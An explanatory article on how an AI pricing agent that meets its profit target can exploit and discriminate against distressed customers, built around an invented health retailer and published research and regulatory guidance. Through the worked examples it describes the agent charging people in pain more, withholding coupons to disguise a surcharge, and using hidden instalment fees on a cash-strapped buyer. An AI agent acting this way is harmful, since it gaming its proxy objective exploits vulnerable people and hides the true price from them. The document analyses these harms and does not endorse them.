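# How an AI agent that meets its sales targets can exploit and discriminate against customers: targeted pricing and promotions

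## What targeted pricing and promotion systems do, and what harm without malfunction means

Targeted pricing and promotion means using data about customers to decide which price, discount or product each of them sees. Online retailers can now use an AI agent to do this. An agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as setting a price or sending an offer. Older tools only help a person decide, whereas an agent can carry out a plan on its own and store past interactions to improve over time, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of British guidance on such agents. An agent told to raise profit may well succeed, and part of the extra profit may come from customers who paid more, or accepted worse terms, because they were ill, rushed or short of money.

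### A health retailer and two of its customers

An online retailer that sells back braces, heat pads and supplements might give an AI agent one goal, to increase profit per visitor, which is the shop's total profit divided by the number of people who come to the site. The agent is allowed to change each price within a set range, decide who gets a coupon, choose the order in which products appear, and answer questions in a chat window. It learns by making different offers to different visitors, recording who buys, and repeating the offers that earned more.

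A woman writes in the chat that back pain has kept her awake for two nights and asks what can be delivered by morning. The agent recommends an expensive brace, sets its price at the top of the band and offers no coupon. Most other visitors who look at that brace in the same hour get a lower price or a coupon. A man then asks about the same brace and mentions that he has just missed a rent payment. The agent offers him a "special deal" with a small payment today and the rest in instalments, and the fees bring the total above what other shoppers pay at once. Both customers buy, and neither learns what anyone else paid. Profit per visitor rises, so the manager who reads the weekly figures concludes that the system is working.

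The man's case is less obvious, because people short of money can usually pay less, and a seller that set prices only by what customers can afford would charge him less than the others. He loses through the payment terms because he cannot pay the full price today, so he looks at the size of the first payment and not at the total.

This retailer is invented, but regulators worry about sellers much like it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, gives hypothetical examples in its draft *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). Each would concern the agency if the seller did not disclose the pricing. A ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggest a life-threatening emergency. A hotel charges more to a guest who seems to be travelling to a funeral. A shop raises the price of security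 cameras for someone whom court filings identify as a recent crime victim.

Parts of such a system are already on the market. Google has been piloting Direct Offers, which let advertisers use its AI search to show an exclusive discount, such as 20 per cent off, to shoppers who seem ready to buy. According to Search Engine Land's *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* (2026), advertisers upload promotions and set limits, and Google's Gemini model assembles an offer to suit the search. Neither account mentions anything like a search for distressed customers. As in the health retailer example, people set the limits and a model picks the offer.

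### Prices, promotions and steering

Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set the price they see. Critics call it surveillance pricing. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, adds that the price must rise with what the seller thinks the customer would pay. The definition covers groups as well as individuals, so it includes charging a higher price to everyone the software labels "urgent".

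People often confuse targeted pricing with dynamic pricing, in which a price changes over time with supply and demand but is the same for everyone at a given moment. If braces had run low that evening and the price had gone up for all visitors, the woman would have seen a dynamic price. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026) report in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* that electronic shelf labels have raised fears of both practices. Social media posts falsely implied that Walmart's planned labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. The company's chief executive, John Furner, replied that the labels are not used to raise prices based on the weather, the time of day or the shopper.

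A difference between two people's prices does not by itself prove personalisation. The seller may be running an A/B test, showing buyers different prices to see how they react, regardless of who they are. In insurance and lending, as the FTC points out, the price has to vary with the customer because the risk does. A careful driver, for example, costs an insurer less. That reason does not apply to the woman with back pain, who costs the retailer no more to serve than anyone else who orders the same brace with the same delivery.

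A targeted promotion is a discount, coupon or offer that a seller shows to some customers and withholds from others. It can have the same effect as a personalised price. A shop that lists a brace at $50 and sends nearly everyone a $10 coupon is in effect charging most customers $40 and the few it left out $50, though the list price appears the same for everyone. FTC staff (2025), in *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study*, describe a similar hypothetical based on documents they obtained from companies such as Mastercard and the pricing-software firm PROS. A pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a special promotion for over-the-counter medicines because it infers that they will buy anyway, and sends the codes to occasional buyers who might shop elsewhere.

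Steering changes which products a person sees or hears recommended, without changing any prices. The same FTC staff imagine software that profiles a shopper as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The parent pays the same price as anyone else for each thermometer, but has a harder time finding the cheaper ones.

A seller can also disguise a price, either by presenting a personalised price as the same for everyone or by hiding the true amount behind discounts and later fees. The man's "special deal" is an example of the second. The FTC gives a clearer example of a disguised price, in which a customer mistakes a higher price, based on data about disposable income, for a loyalty discount.

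### What the seller tries to estimate

All these techniques rely on willingness to pay, the most a customer would pay for a product at that moment. It depends on how much the customer needs the product, how much money they have, and what alternatives are available. The word "willingness" can mislead, because a rich person with a mild ache may be willing to pay more than a poor person in agony. The woman's willingness to pay is high tonight because she needs relief and there may be no other shop that can deliver by morning. It may return to normal next week.

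Consumer surplus is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus what the buyer pays. If the brace is worth $70 to her and she pays $40, her surplus is $30; at $60 it is $10. She still gains from buying, which matters to those who defend the practice, but $20 has moved from her to the shop. In theory, a monopolist that knew everyone's willingness to pay could take the whole surplus. Real sellers take less. Gonzaga explains that a seller's estimates are imperfect, so it may price below them to avoid losing buyers whose limit it has overestimated, and that competitors may also hold prices down. The note cites online experiments by Vulkan and Shem-Tov in which volunteers played competing sellers and knew exactly what each fictional buyer would pay. On average, they charged about 64 per cent of that amount, however many rivals they faced.

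A seller can usually set prices without knowing the most each person would pay, by using price elasticity, the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. Among shoppers with an elasticity of 2, a 5 per cent price rise reduces sales by roughly 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.2, the same rise reduces sales by about 1 per cent. People in pain or in a hurry tend to have low elasticity, and an agent needs to know little else about them to set a price.

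Gonzaga breaks the process into three steps: collect data, estimate willingness to pay, then choose a price and a way to deliver it. Customers volunteer some of the data, such as an address. The firm observes other data, such as past purchases or the speed of a click, and infers some, including income and health. It cannot observe willingness to pay directly, only whether a person bought at the price offered, so it uses a statistical model to estimate from many such outcomes which traits go with accepting a higher price. The practice also requires that buyers cannot easily resell to one another and that the seller has some market power, meaning it can charge above cost without losing all its customers to rivals. Urgency supplies some of that power, because a customer who needs a brace by the next morning may have no other option, even if the shop has dozens of competitors on an ordinary day.

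Chat gives the seller richer data. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) makes this point about shoppers who send their own AI agent to buy for them. The agent is useful only if the customer tells it something about themselves, and its conversation with the seller can then reveal what the customer would pay, though nobody chose to disclose it. The paper calls this preference leakage. The woman leaked her preferences directly, by asking for help. Such conversations are no longer rare. According to a figure cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), roughly 23 per cent of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025.

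### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable customer is a person whose health, finances, circumstances or understanding make them easier to harm in a purchase. *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk and says anyone can become vulnerable. In the regulator's October 2020 survey, during the pandemic, 53 per cent of adults showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability, though not all of them would come to harm. Business Companion's *Part 1. Types of vulnerability*, a British guide for traders, says that vulnerability changes over time and that illness or low income can cause it.

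So the retailer could not protect these two customers with a fixed list of names, because on most days neither would be on it. A remark in a chat identifies them. The FCA wants firms to spot such signs of vulnerability so that they can take more care, but the retailer's agent uses them to choose an offer.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Writers on this subject use "proxy" for two unrelated things. One is a proxy objective, a measurable target used in place of what a firm or society wants. The retailer presumably wants a lasting business with customers who come back and no trouble with regulators. Profit per visitor is a convenient proxy for that because the agent can compute it every night, but it leaves out whatever happens after the sale.

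A proxy variable is a piece of data that reveals a sensitive trait without naming it. A postcode, for example, can hint at income or ethnicity. FTC staff describe a retailer that sees a shopper choose fast delivery for infant formula and infers that the shopper is a rushed parent who may be less sensitive to price. In the health shop, a visitor who never mentions pain but searches for braces at three in the morning and chooses next-day delivery gives the agent much the same information as the woman did. Proxy variables help the agent find the customers from whom it can get more of whatever its proxy objective measures.

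### Harm without malfunction

Harm without malfunction is harm that occurs when the code runs as its designers intended, it predicts customers' behavior accurately, and the agent meets its target. It excludes cases where someone broke into the system or someone at the firm ordered the harm.

In the running example, the woman is harmed without a wrong prediction, a bug or deliberate fraud by a manager. If the agent had misjudged her and quoted a price she refused, the shop would have lost the sale and had a reason, in its own figures, to improve the model. If a bug had doubled the price for everyone who opened the chat, a programmer could have found the faulty line. If a manager had told the agent to add a surcharge whenever someone mentioned pain and to label it a discount, the manager would have been responsible for the fraud. Better engineering would not help in her case, because a more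 accurate model would find people like her more reliably.

The condition that nobody ordered the harm is the least stable of the five. If a manager reads the complaints, understands where the extra profit comes from and leaves the target in place, the harm becomes partly that manager's choice, even though the manager never ordered it.

Firms need to distinguish an agent that malfunctions from one that works as intended but cheats customers or breaks the law, even though the word "malfunction" can cover both. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses to check that an agent delivers the right results, behaves as intended and complies with consumer law. The health retailer's agent passes the first two checks, at least judged by the intentions the retailer wrote down, but could still fail the third. According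 to a summary by the law firm Cripps, the CMA's research on agents names optimisation itself, alongside training data, as a possible source of systematically unfair outcomes.

Those who record AI accidents differ on whether to count harm from systems that work properly. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) started from a database of more than 800 cases and kept 283, counting only harms that came from a failure of the technology. A pricing agent that worked properly would have been excluded. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, given in *Name it to tame it*, would include the agent because it covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system. But an overcharge fits this definition awkwardly, because the listed harms include injury, breaches of fundamental rights and damage to property, but not plain financial loss.

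Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. They classed 796 of the incidents as system failures, in which a system broke down, made errors or came under attack. The rest cannot serve as a count of harm without malfunction, because they include scams by outsiders who misused a working system. But the filings suggest that companies pay more attention to system failures than to discrimination and privacy harms. Companies named the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures and for fewer than half of the discrimination and privacy incidents. The gap narrowed from 2024 on, when companies omitted the relevant risk for 19 per cent of system failures and 30 per cent of a wider group of incidents that includes discrimination and privacy.

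### Four answers to "what went wrong?"

If nothing broke, people can disagree about what, if anything, went wrong at the health retailer. They give four main answers.

- Nothing much: both customers agreed to the price, and charging some people more can let a shop charge others less.
- The shop exploited people in difficulty, getting more out of them because pain or a missed rent payment left them little room to refuse.
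- The shop treated people unequally, giving two customers different deals on the same product because of who they were or what had happened to them.
- The retailer gave the agent the wrong objective, one that counted the money coming in and left out the harm to the people paying it.

All four can be partly right. Gonzaga holds that personalised pricing is typically good for competition and often for consumers, but can also enable exploitation. The shop may have exploited the woman even if her extra $20 paid for a coupon that let a poorer customer buy a brace. If disabled people mention pain more often than others do, the same offer is also unequal treatment. A badly chosen objective would explain how the agent arrived at that offer, but we can only call the objective bad if we already have a view of what the shop owed her.

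## How a correctly working optimiser comes to give distressed customers a worse deal

The health retailer's agent sets its offers by repeating a short cycle. It takes in data about a visitor, estimates how likely that visitor is to buy at each price, chooses a price or an offer, records whether the visitor bought, and updates its estimate before the next visitor arrives. If people who mention pain keep buying at prices that others refuse, the agent will learn to charge them more without anyone having to write a rule about pain.

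### Estimating what a customer would pay

A conversation can be enough to estimate closely the most a customer would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* tested this with a language model that shopped for headphones on behalf of a consumer whom the researchers had described to it, such as a consultant who flies often. A second model played the seller, and a third read the transcript and estimated the most the consumer would pay. The estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the maximums the researchers intended, which ran from $50 to $500, and missed by $48 on average. Removing the consumer's occupation, possessions and financial remarks from the transcripts made little difference, because the buyer's questions and comparisons still indicated what the consumer would pay. When the researchers gave the buyer a secret budget figure instead of a description, the estimates rose by only 21 cents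 for each extra dollar of budget. These shoppers were AI models playing written characters, and real customers may be harder to read.

Sellers also draw on records. *SALE* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026) separates the facts a seller can verify, such as a borrower's repayment history, from those that buyers report themselves and may falsify. In its model, the most a buyer would pay is a weighted sum of the buyer's traits plus random noise, and only a few of the traits matter. The seller starts out knowing neither the weights nor the most a buyer would pay. Buyers in the model misreport their traits to get a lower price, as a driver might understate mileage to an insurer. The woman with back pain instead volunteers a fact that will raise her price, because she has no idea it will have that effect.

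### Learning prices by trial and error

A customer who refuses a brace at $50 would also refuse it at $55, and one who accepts at $50 would also have accepted at $45 (Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues, *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers*, 2025). Neither response reveals the most the customer would pay, so the seller has to try different prices on many similar visitors.

Computer scientists call the usual methods for this bandit algorithms, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to decide how long to test them before settling on the one that seems best. In pricing, each possible price is a machine, and its payout is the seller's average earnings at that price. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) traces the comparison to Rothschild's work in 1974.

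Testing prices costs money because some trial prices are too high to win a sale and others are lower than they need to be. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes retailers' price experiments as balancing profit now against learning that brings profit later. Zou and colleagues reduce the cost of testing by using verified facts to narrow the range of trial prices for each buyer. Buyers whose records suggest they would pay more therefore get higher trial prices, so the seller treats customers differently even during the experiment.

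A plain bandit would find one best price for all visitors, while a contextual bandit uses information about the situation and can find a different best price for each kind of visitor. In the work of Lykouris and colleagues, this information describes the product on sale, but a seller can use the same approach with information about the customer, such as a remark about pain or a search at three in the morning.

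### Example A: a customer who cannot wait

Suppose a brace costs the retailer $20 and half of the visitors have told the agent that they are in pain. Ordinary visitors can shop around, and the probability that one of them buys at a price of p dollars is 1 − p/60, so nobody in this group pays $60. The visitors in pain have no time to look elsewhere, and their probability of buying is 1 − p/100. Profit per visitor is the probability of a sale multiplied by p − 20. After enough trials, the agent's estimates would approach these figures:

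| Price | Ordinary visitors who buy | Profit per ordinary visitor | Distressed visitors who buy | Profit per distressed visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 33% | $6.67 | 60% | $12.00 |
| $47.50 | 21% | $5.73 | 52.5% | $14.44 |
| $60 | 0% | $0 | 40% | $16.00 |

The most profitable single price is $47.50, which earns the shop $10.08 per visitor. If the agent can charge the groups separately, it settles on $40 for ordinary visitors and $60 for those in pain. The manager sees only that profit has risen by about 12 per cent, to $11.33 per visitor.

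The change raises average consumer surplus for ordinary visitors from $1.30 to $3.33 and lowers it for distressed visitors from $13.78 to $8.00, counting visitors who do not buy as zero. Distressed visitors lose because some pay more and others no longer buy. Between 52 and 53 of every 100 distressed visitors bought a brace at $47.50, but only 40 do at $60.

The shop sells as many braces as before, because extra sales to ordinary visitors replace those lost to people in pain. Customers as a whole lose about 60 cents more per visitor than the shop gains. Other assumptions about demand could turn this net loss into a net gain, but the agent would make the same choice either way, because its target includes only the shop's gain.

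### The rule behind the two prices

The agent's two prices follow a standard rule in economics:

(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

The left-hand side is the share of the price that the seller keeps as profit. The rule comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small price rise. If the shop raises a price by 1 per cent, it gains 1 per cent of the price on every sale it keeps. If elasticity is 2, it also loses 2 per cent of its sales, along with the margin between price and cost on each one. Raising the price increases profit as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when the price equals the elasticity multiplied by the margin, which is the rule rearranged.

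At $40, ordinary visitors have an elasticity of 2, so half of the price is profit, while at $60, distressed visitors have an elasticity of 1.5, so two thirds of the price is profit. The common price of $47.50 is higher than the shop's best price for ordinary visitors and lower than its best price for distressed ones. Ordinary visitors have an elasticity of 3.8 at that price and would buy much more if it fell. Distressed visitors have an elasticity of about 0.9, so the shop would take in more money from them by raising it.

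The rule cannot hold when elasticity is below 1, because the profit on each sale would have to exceed the price. So the agent keeps raising the price until customers start to leave faster or it reaches a limit someone has set, such as the top of the retailer's permitted range or a cap on the gap between two customers' prices. A bandit algorithm reaches roughly the same price without the formula, by comparing average profits at different prices.

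The brace costs the same to supply in both cases, and the customer's need affects the price only through elasticity. A visitor who needs the brace badly but can easily buy it from another shop has high elasticity and so gets a low price.

### How the same prices look when a coupon creates them

Customers would probably object to a shop that openly charged people in pain $20 more. The agent can create the same price difference by listing the brace at $60 for everyone and sending a $20 discount code to visitors who have not mentioned pain. Those who get no code see an ordinary list price and have no reason to suspect a surcharge.

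The agent can end up giving distressed customers a worse deal without trying to hide anything, because marketers already use software to find customers who would buy without a discount. An uplift model estimates how much an offer changes the probability that a person will buy. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes the usual four groups of customers. "Sure things" buy with or without the offer, "lost causes" don't buy in either case, "do-not-disturbs" buy only if they don't get the offer, and "persuadables" buy only if they do. The seller wants to spend its coupons on the persuadables. A customer who needs a brace by morning looks much like a sure thing, so the agent is likely to withhold the coupon.

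*LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind at iFood, a food-delivery company. A language model estimates the smallest discount at which a customer would buy. This amounts to estimating willingness to pay, since a person who needs $20 off a $60 brace is willing to pay about $40. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. For a visitor in pain in Example A, it would ideally put 40 per cent on "needs no discount", 20 per cent on "needs $20 off" and 40 per cent on "will not buy". Customers who need no discount would also buy with a coupon, so the chance of a sale is 40 per cent without the $20 coupon and 60 per cent with it.

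The seller then has to decide whether the extra sales are worth the coupons. If all distressed visitors got the code, 60 in 100 would use it, but 40 of those 60 would have bought anyway. The shop would give away 60 coupons worth $20 each to gain 20 sales. Each extra sale would cost $60 in coupons but earn only $40 before that cost. Ordinary visitors never buy at the list price, so each coupon they use brings in a new sale and costs only $20. An agent that maximises profit therefore sends the code to ordinary visitors and not to distressed ones.

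*Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The system divides the predicted increase in a user's response by the expected cost of the coupon, then picks the coupon value with the highest ratio. If that ratio is below a threshold, the system issues no coupon. The paper describes incentives as redundant for users who are already keen to buy.

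Whether visitors in pain get the coupon depends partly on the agent's target. With no limit on coupons, an agent that maximised the number of sales would send the code to both groups, because both buy more at $40 than at $60. *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling* (2019) warns that a campaign aimed at sales can lose money when the coupons cost more than the revenue they add. For every 100 visitors in pain, the coupons would cost $1,200, and the 20 extra sales would bring in the same amount at the list price. The shop would therefore be worse off by the $400 it paid for the extra braces. Correcting this mistake makes the shop's targeting more profitable and takes the discount away from visitors in pain. A tight budget has a similar effect. *Next Best Action* (2026) calculates the best way to distribute coupons among groups of riders. The best policy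 was highly selective at the historical coupon rate, but spread coupons across every stage of the customer relationship when there was no budget limit.

Companies find these methods worth using. In a one-month trial with lapsed iFood customers across Brazil, Midavaine and colleagues' system raised purchases by 1 per cent and cut promotion costs by 6 per cent compared with the previous system, and iFood then extended it to all lapsed customers. At Kuaishou, revenue on traffic with coupons rose by 18 per cent compared with an older system. Neither trial shows that anyone in distress lost a discount. The iFood system worked with clusters based on city, time of day and stage of the customer relationship, and the published results cover purchases and promotion costs, not who went without a coupon. But a system that saves money by withholding discounts from people who would buy anyway will also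 withhold them from people who would buy anyway because they are desperate, if its data can identify them.

The way the agent updates its estimates can also make it hard to reverse a decision to withhold a coupon. If it never sends the code to people who mention pain, its records contain no evidence of how they would have responded at $40. Yang and colleagues assume that every kind of user has some chance of receiving each offer, because otherwise nobody could separate the effect of the coupon from the habits of the people who got it. A careful seller therefore keeps sending a few coupons at random, so some customers in pain get one by chance.

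### Example B: a customer who misjudges the cost

The man who missed a rent payment loses in a different way. Suppose customers who are short of money value a brace at anything between $0 and $60, with every amount equally likely. The agent offers it for $15 now plus later charges that average $35, including instalment and late fees. Customers expect those charges to be $5, so they think the brace costs $20 in total, and the two thirds who value it at more than that buy it.

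The shop collects an average of $50 per sale, $30 more than its cost, and two thirds of visitors buy, so its profit is $20 per visitor. Buyers value the brace at $40 on average, $10 less than they pay. Average surplus across all visitors is −$6.67, and three quarters of the buyers would have been better off buying nothing. With a plain price of $40, a third of visitors would buy, the shop would make $6.67 per visitor, and average surplus would be $3.33.

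The shop's most profitable price is $40 if these customers fully understand what they will pay. If they had foreseen the full $50, only one in six would have bought, and the shop would have made a profit of $5 per visitor. The hidden charges triple the shop's profit only because customers misjudge them.

No one at the shop has to plan this either. The agent tries different splits between the first payment and the later charges, and finds that raising the first payment quickly reduces sales, while raising the later charges hardly affects them. It has no record of what customers expected to pay, so it cannot tell people who knowingly accepted expensive credit from those who misunderstood the offer.

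Example B also shows how a broader measure can fail. If we add the shop's profit to the customers' surplus, the offer with hidden charges scores $13.33 per visitor and the plain price only $10. The total is higher because more people end up with a brace that is worth more to them than the $20 it cost to supply. But the shop's profit is larger than that total, so the customers are left with a loss.

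Customers can lose money on later charges even if they have read the terms. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played both renters and sellers. The sellers listed cars at about $70 a day, below their $80 cost, as add-on pricing theory predicts, and made up the difference with a refuelling charge and a pre-ticked optional extra. Simulated renters opened the terms on 82.5 per cent of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. With advice and reminders from an AI assistant, they cancelled in time on 93 per cent, which suggests that most of the missed cancellations were oversights. Real people read far less. Huang and Xiao cite field data in which between 0.1 and 1 per cent of shoppers opened a software licence, so real customers are more likely to misjudge the charges in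 the first place.

### When distress lowers the price

Lack of money usually makes people more sensitive to price, and the pricing rule then favours them. *Unequal expenditure switching*, a study of Swiss households around the sharp rise of the franc in 2015, found that demand was substantially more price elastic among lower-income households than among richer ones. If the maximum prices that a group of poorer customers would pay the health shop for a brace were spread evenly up to $40, the agent would charge them $30, which is $10 less than it charges ordinary customers. It lowers their price because doing so increases profit, which is also why it raises the price for people in pain.

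So we cannot predict from distress alone whether the price will rise or fall. It rises when customers have few alternatives or cannot wait, because fewer of them leave as the price goes up. If a customer is both poor and in a hurry, poverty pushes the price down while urgency pushes it up. Someone in severe pain who has little money might therefore get the same price as a well-off customer with a mild ache.

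When customers misjudge costs, the visible price can go down while the total they pay goes up. The agent lowers the first payment, as it would lower the whole price for any price-sensitive group, and recovers the money through charges that have less effect on the decision to buy. An investigator who compared only advertised prices might find that poorer customers were getting discounts and miss what happened to the man with the instalment plan.

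### Why the target does not register the harm

In both examples, profit per visitor rises, and the agent's records look the same as if it had served its customers better. If a runner who loves a particular brand of brace and a woman who has not slept for two nights both pay $60, the agent records two identical sales. Willingness to pay depends on both how much a product is worth to someone and how hard it is for them to refuse it, and the agent cannot separate the two from purchase records. When a visitor in pain turns down the $60 price and goes without a brace, the agent records no sale, just as it does for someone who was only browsing.

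Some research on pricing algorithms even treats what customers keep as a loss. Researchers measure an algorithm's "regret", the income it missed compared with some ideal seller. In the simplest version that Lykouris and colleagues describe, the ideal seller charges each customer the most that customer would pay. If the woman would have paid $70 and gets the brace for $40, the algorithm's regret is $30, the same as the surplus she kept. Zou and colleagues compare their algorithm with a less demanding ideal, a seller that knows how customers' traits affect what they would pay but not each person's exact limit. This seller leaves many customers with some surplus, but only because it doesn't know exactly how much more they would pay.

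A customer's regret tends to come after the sale, and the firm may never hear about it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester on customers who had recently bought a product that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8 per cent fewer orders over the next 28 months, and a one-month trial would have missed nearly all of that drop. The effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers.

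The loss could outweigh what the shop gains. In Example A, charging distressed visitors $60 instead of $47.50 earns the shop about $1.56 more per visitor. If they then cut their later orders by 14.8 per cent, the shop would lose money overall whenever it could otherwise have expected more than about $10.50 in future profit from each of them. This is only an illustration, because Anderson and Simester studied a different market. Their customers also had to see the lower price before they could react to it. People who never learn that others received a coupon have nothing to resent, so the disguise removes a reaction that might eventually have reduced the shop's sales. In Xie's model, too, a price above the buyer's limit damages the relationship only if the buyer can trace the offer to the seller.

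Debt may never appear in the retailer's figures as a harm. When the man pays a late fee, the fee counts as income that week. If he then falls behind on his electricity bill, the retailer does not know about it.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Profit per visitor may be a fair sign of good service while a shop's staff raise it mainly by stocking better braces and delivering them faster. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of price, coupon and fee will also find the ones that raise profit by making customers worse off, and it has no reason to prefer improving the service. The more offers it can try,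 the less reliably a rise in profit indicates that customers were well served.

This is a failure from the retailer's point of view only if the retailer wants something besides profit or the customers find out. Otherwise, the measure still works for the retailer, and any objection has to be made from the point of view of the customers or society.

A firm that wants something else can change the target. *Next Best Action* uses a customer's expected value over the whole relationship, which would count the orders lost when a customer leaves in anger, but not the losses of a customer who stays because they are in debt to the shop. Firms can also penalise harm directly. Huang and Xiao charge their simulated sellers $8 for the complaint that follows a mishandled fee. But a small penalty may not change the agent's behaviour. If every buyer in Example B complained and each complaint cost the shop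 $8, profit would fall from $20 to $14.67 per visitor. That is still more than twice what the shop would earn with a plain $40 price, so the agent would keep the hidden charges.

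## The case that personalised prices help more buyers than they hurt

Separate prices raised the shop's profit in Example A, but they also helped its ordinary visitors, who got a lower price and bought more braces. Many economists and retailers defend personalised pricing on the grounds that it helps customers like these.

### The people one price shuts out

A shop that charges everyone the same has to choose between a low price that many people will pay and a high price that only some will. If the high price earns more, the shop turns away people who would have paid more than the product cost to supply. A discount for those people alone lets them buy, and lets the shop profit from the sale, without changing the price for anyone else.

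CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, adds that price-sensitive customers are often poorer, so the savings go to people with tight budgets. CCIA's *Personalized Discounts, Public Gains* also cites a test from the economist Hal Varian. If a firm sells more units under personalised prices than it would at one price, total surplus (the buyers' surplus plus the seller's profit) has probably gone up.

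Varian's test concerns the total surplus, not how buyers and sellers divide it. A monopolist that knew the most each buyer was willing to pay would keep all of it.

### How the grouping of customers decides who gains

In practice, sellers sort customers into groups and set a price for each group. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows that when the seller has no rivals, the effect on customers can vary enormously.

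For example, suppose the health shop sells an online exercise course that costs nothing to supply to one more person. Of six interested people, two would pay up to $20, two up to $40 and two up to $60.

| How the shop groups them | Prices | Buyers | Shop's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | $40 | 4 | $160 | $40 |
| {20, 20, 40, 60} and {40, 60} | $20 and $40 | 6 | $160 | $80 |
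| {20, 20, 40, 60, 60} and {40} | $60 and $40 | 3 | $160 | $0 |
| Each person separately | $20, $40 or $60 | 6 | $240 | $0 |

In the second row, the first group contains so many people with little to spend that a $20 price earns as much as a $40 one. If the shop charges $20, everybody buys and consumer surplus doubles. In the third row, the larger group has enough $60 customers to make $60 as profitable as $40. If the shop charges $60, half of the six go without and the other half gain nothing. (The shop is exactly indifferent between two prices in these groups. A slightly different mix of customers would give it a definite reason to choose the one shown.)

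Bergemann and his co-authors proved that, depending on how customers are grouped for pricing, the gains can be divided between the seller and customers in any way that meets three conditions: customers do not lose by buying, the seller earns at least as much as it would from one price, and the total gain is no larger than if everyone who values the product above its cost bought it. So economic theory alone cannot settle whether personalised pricing helps customers as a whole.

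The shop has no reason to prefer the second row to the third, and an agent that maximises profit would choose the fourth if its data allowed. In a 2013 version of the paper, Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds the data and wants to help consumers. It could release just enough information to sellers to produce something like the second row. But it would have to split people who would pay the same amount into different groups at random, as happens to the two $40 customers, so people would still have a reason to hide what they would pay.

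The same version cites a result that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920. If two groups both buy at the single price, and demand in each falls in a straight line as the price rises, separate prices leave the number of sales unchanged and reduce total surplus. Example A fits this description, which is why its customers lost more than the shop gained. The argument about access is stronger where a single price shuts out a whole group.

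### A recruitment site tries personal prices

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports two pricing experiments run in 2015 with ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers. The buyers were businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees, that wanted to fill one to three jobs. Before the experiments, the monthly subscription was $99.

In the first experiment, 7,867 prospective customers filled in a form about their business and the job, including its location, type of work and benefits. Each then saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. The researchers turned the form answers into 133 variables and used machine learning to estimate how different customers responded to price. Raising the price from $99 to $199 cut sales by only a quarter, which showed that ZipRecruiter had been charging far less than it could.

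Dubé and Misra calculated that ZipRecruiter's most profitable single price was $327. Personalised prices would raise revenue per prospective customer by another 19 per cent, from about $39 to $47. Nearly all of the increase would be profit, because an extra customer cost the company almost nothing to serve. Under personalised prices, 63 per cent of customers would pay less than $327. But total consumer surplus would fall by 25 per cent, because some of the others would pay far more, in one case $6,292. The average customer would lose about $24, roughly three times what ZipRecruiter would gain.

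About a quarter of these prices were higher than any the experiment had tested, so the estimates for them are less reliable. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. With prices capped at $499, revenue would still be 8 per cent higher than at the $327 price, and consumer surplus would be only 2 per cent lower.

The second experiment tested the capped prices on new customers. Revenue was $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $22.57 at $99. The advantage over $249 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Revenue was close to the predictions, which supports the model, but the consumer surplus figures are still estimates because nobody can directly observe what a purchase is worth to a buyer.

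The 63 per cent also depends on which price the personalised prices are compared with. Every price the model recommended for the first group of customers was above the existing price of $99, so none of them would have paid less. Dubé and Misra use $327 as the benchmark because they expect a company to find its most profitable single price eventually. But ZipRecruiter settled on $249 for everyone, and compared with that, the capped personalised prices would reduce consumer surplus by 11 per cent.

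### Cab rides in Prague

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, found a similar split among cab riders in Prague. On the ride-hailing app Liftago, nearby drivers bid for each trip, and the rider often has to choose between a cheaper car and one that arrives sooner. The researchers used 1.9 million requests to estimate how much individual riders cared about price and about waiting, then simulated what would happen on the most common evening route if Liftago set the prices itself.

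Personalised prices lowered consumer surplus by about 2 per cent compared with prices that did not depend on the rider. Total surplus rose by about 5 per cent, with the gains going to Liftago and the drivers. Even so, 62.5 per cent of riders were better off. Riders most sensitive to both price and waiting had nearly three times as much surplus, while those least sensitive to both lost half of theirs.

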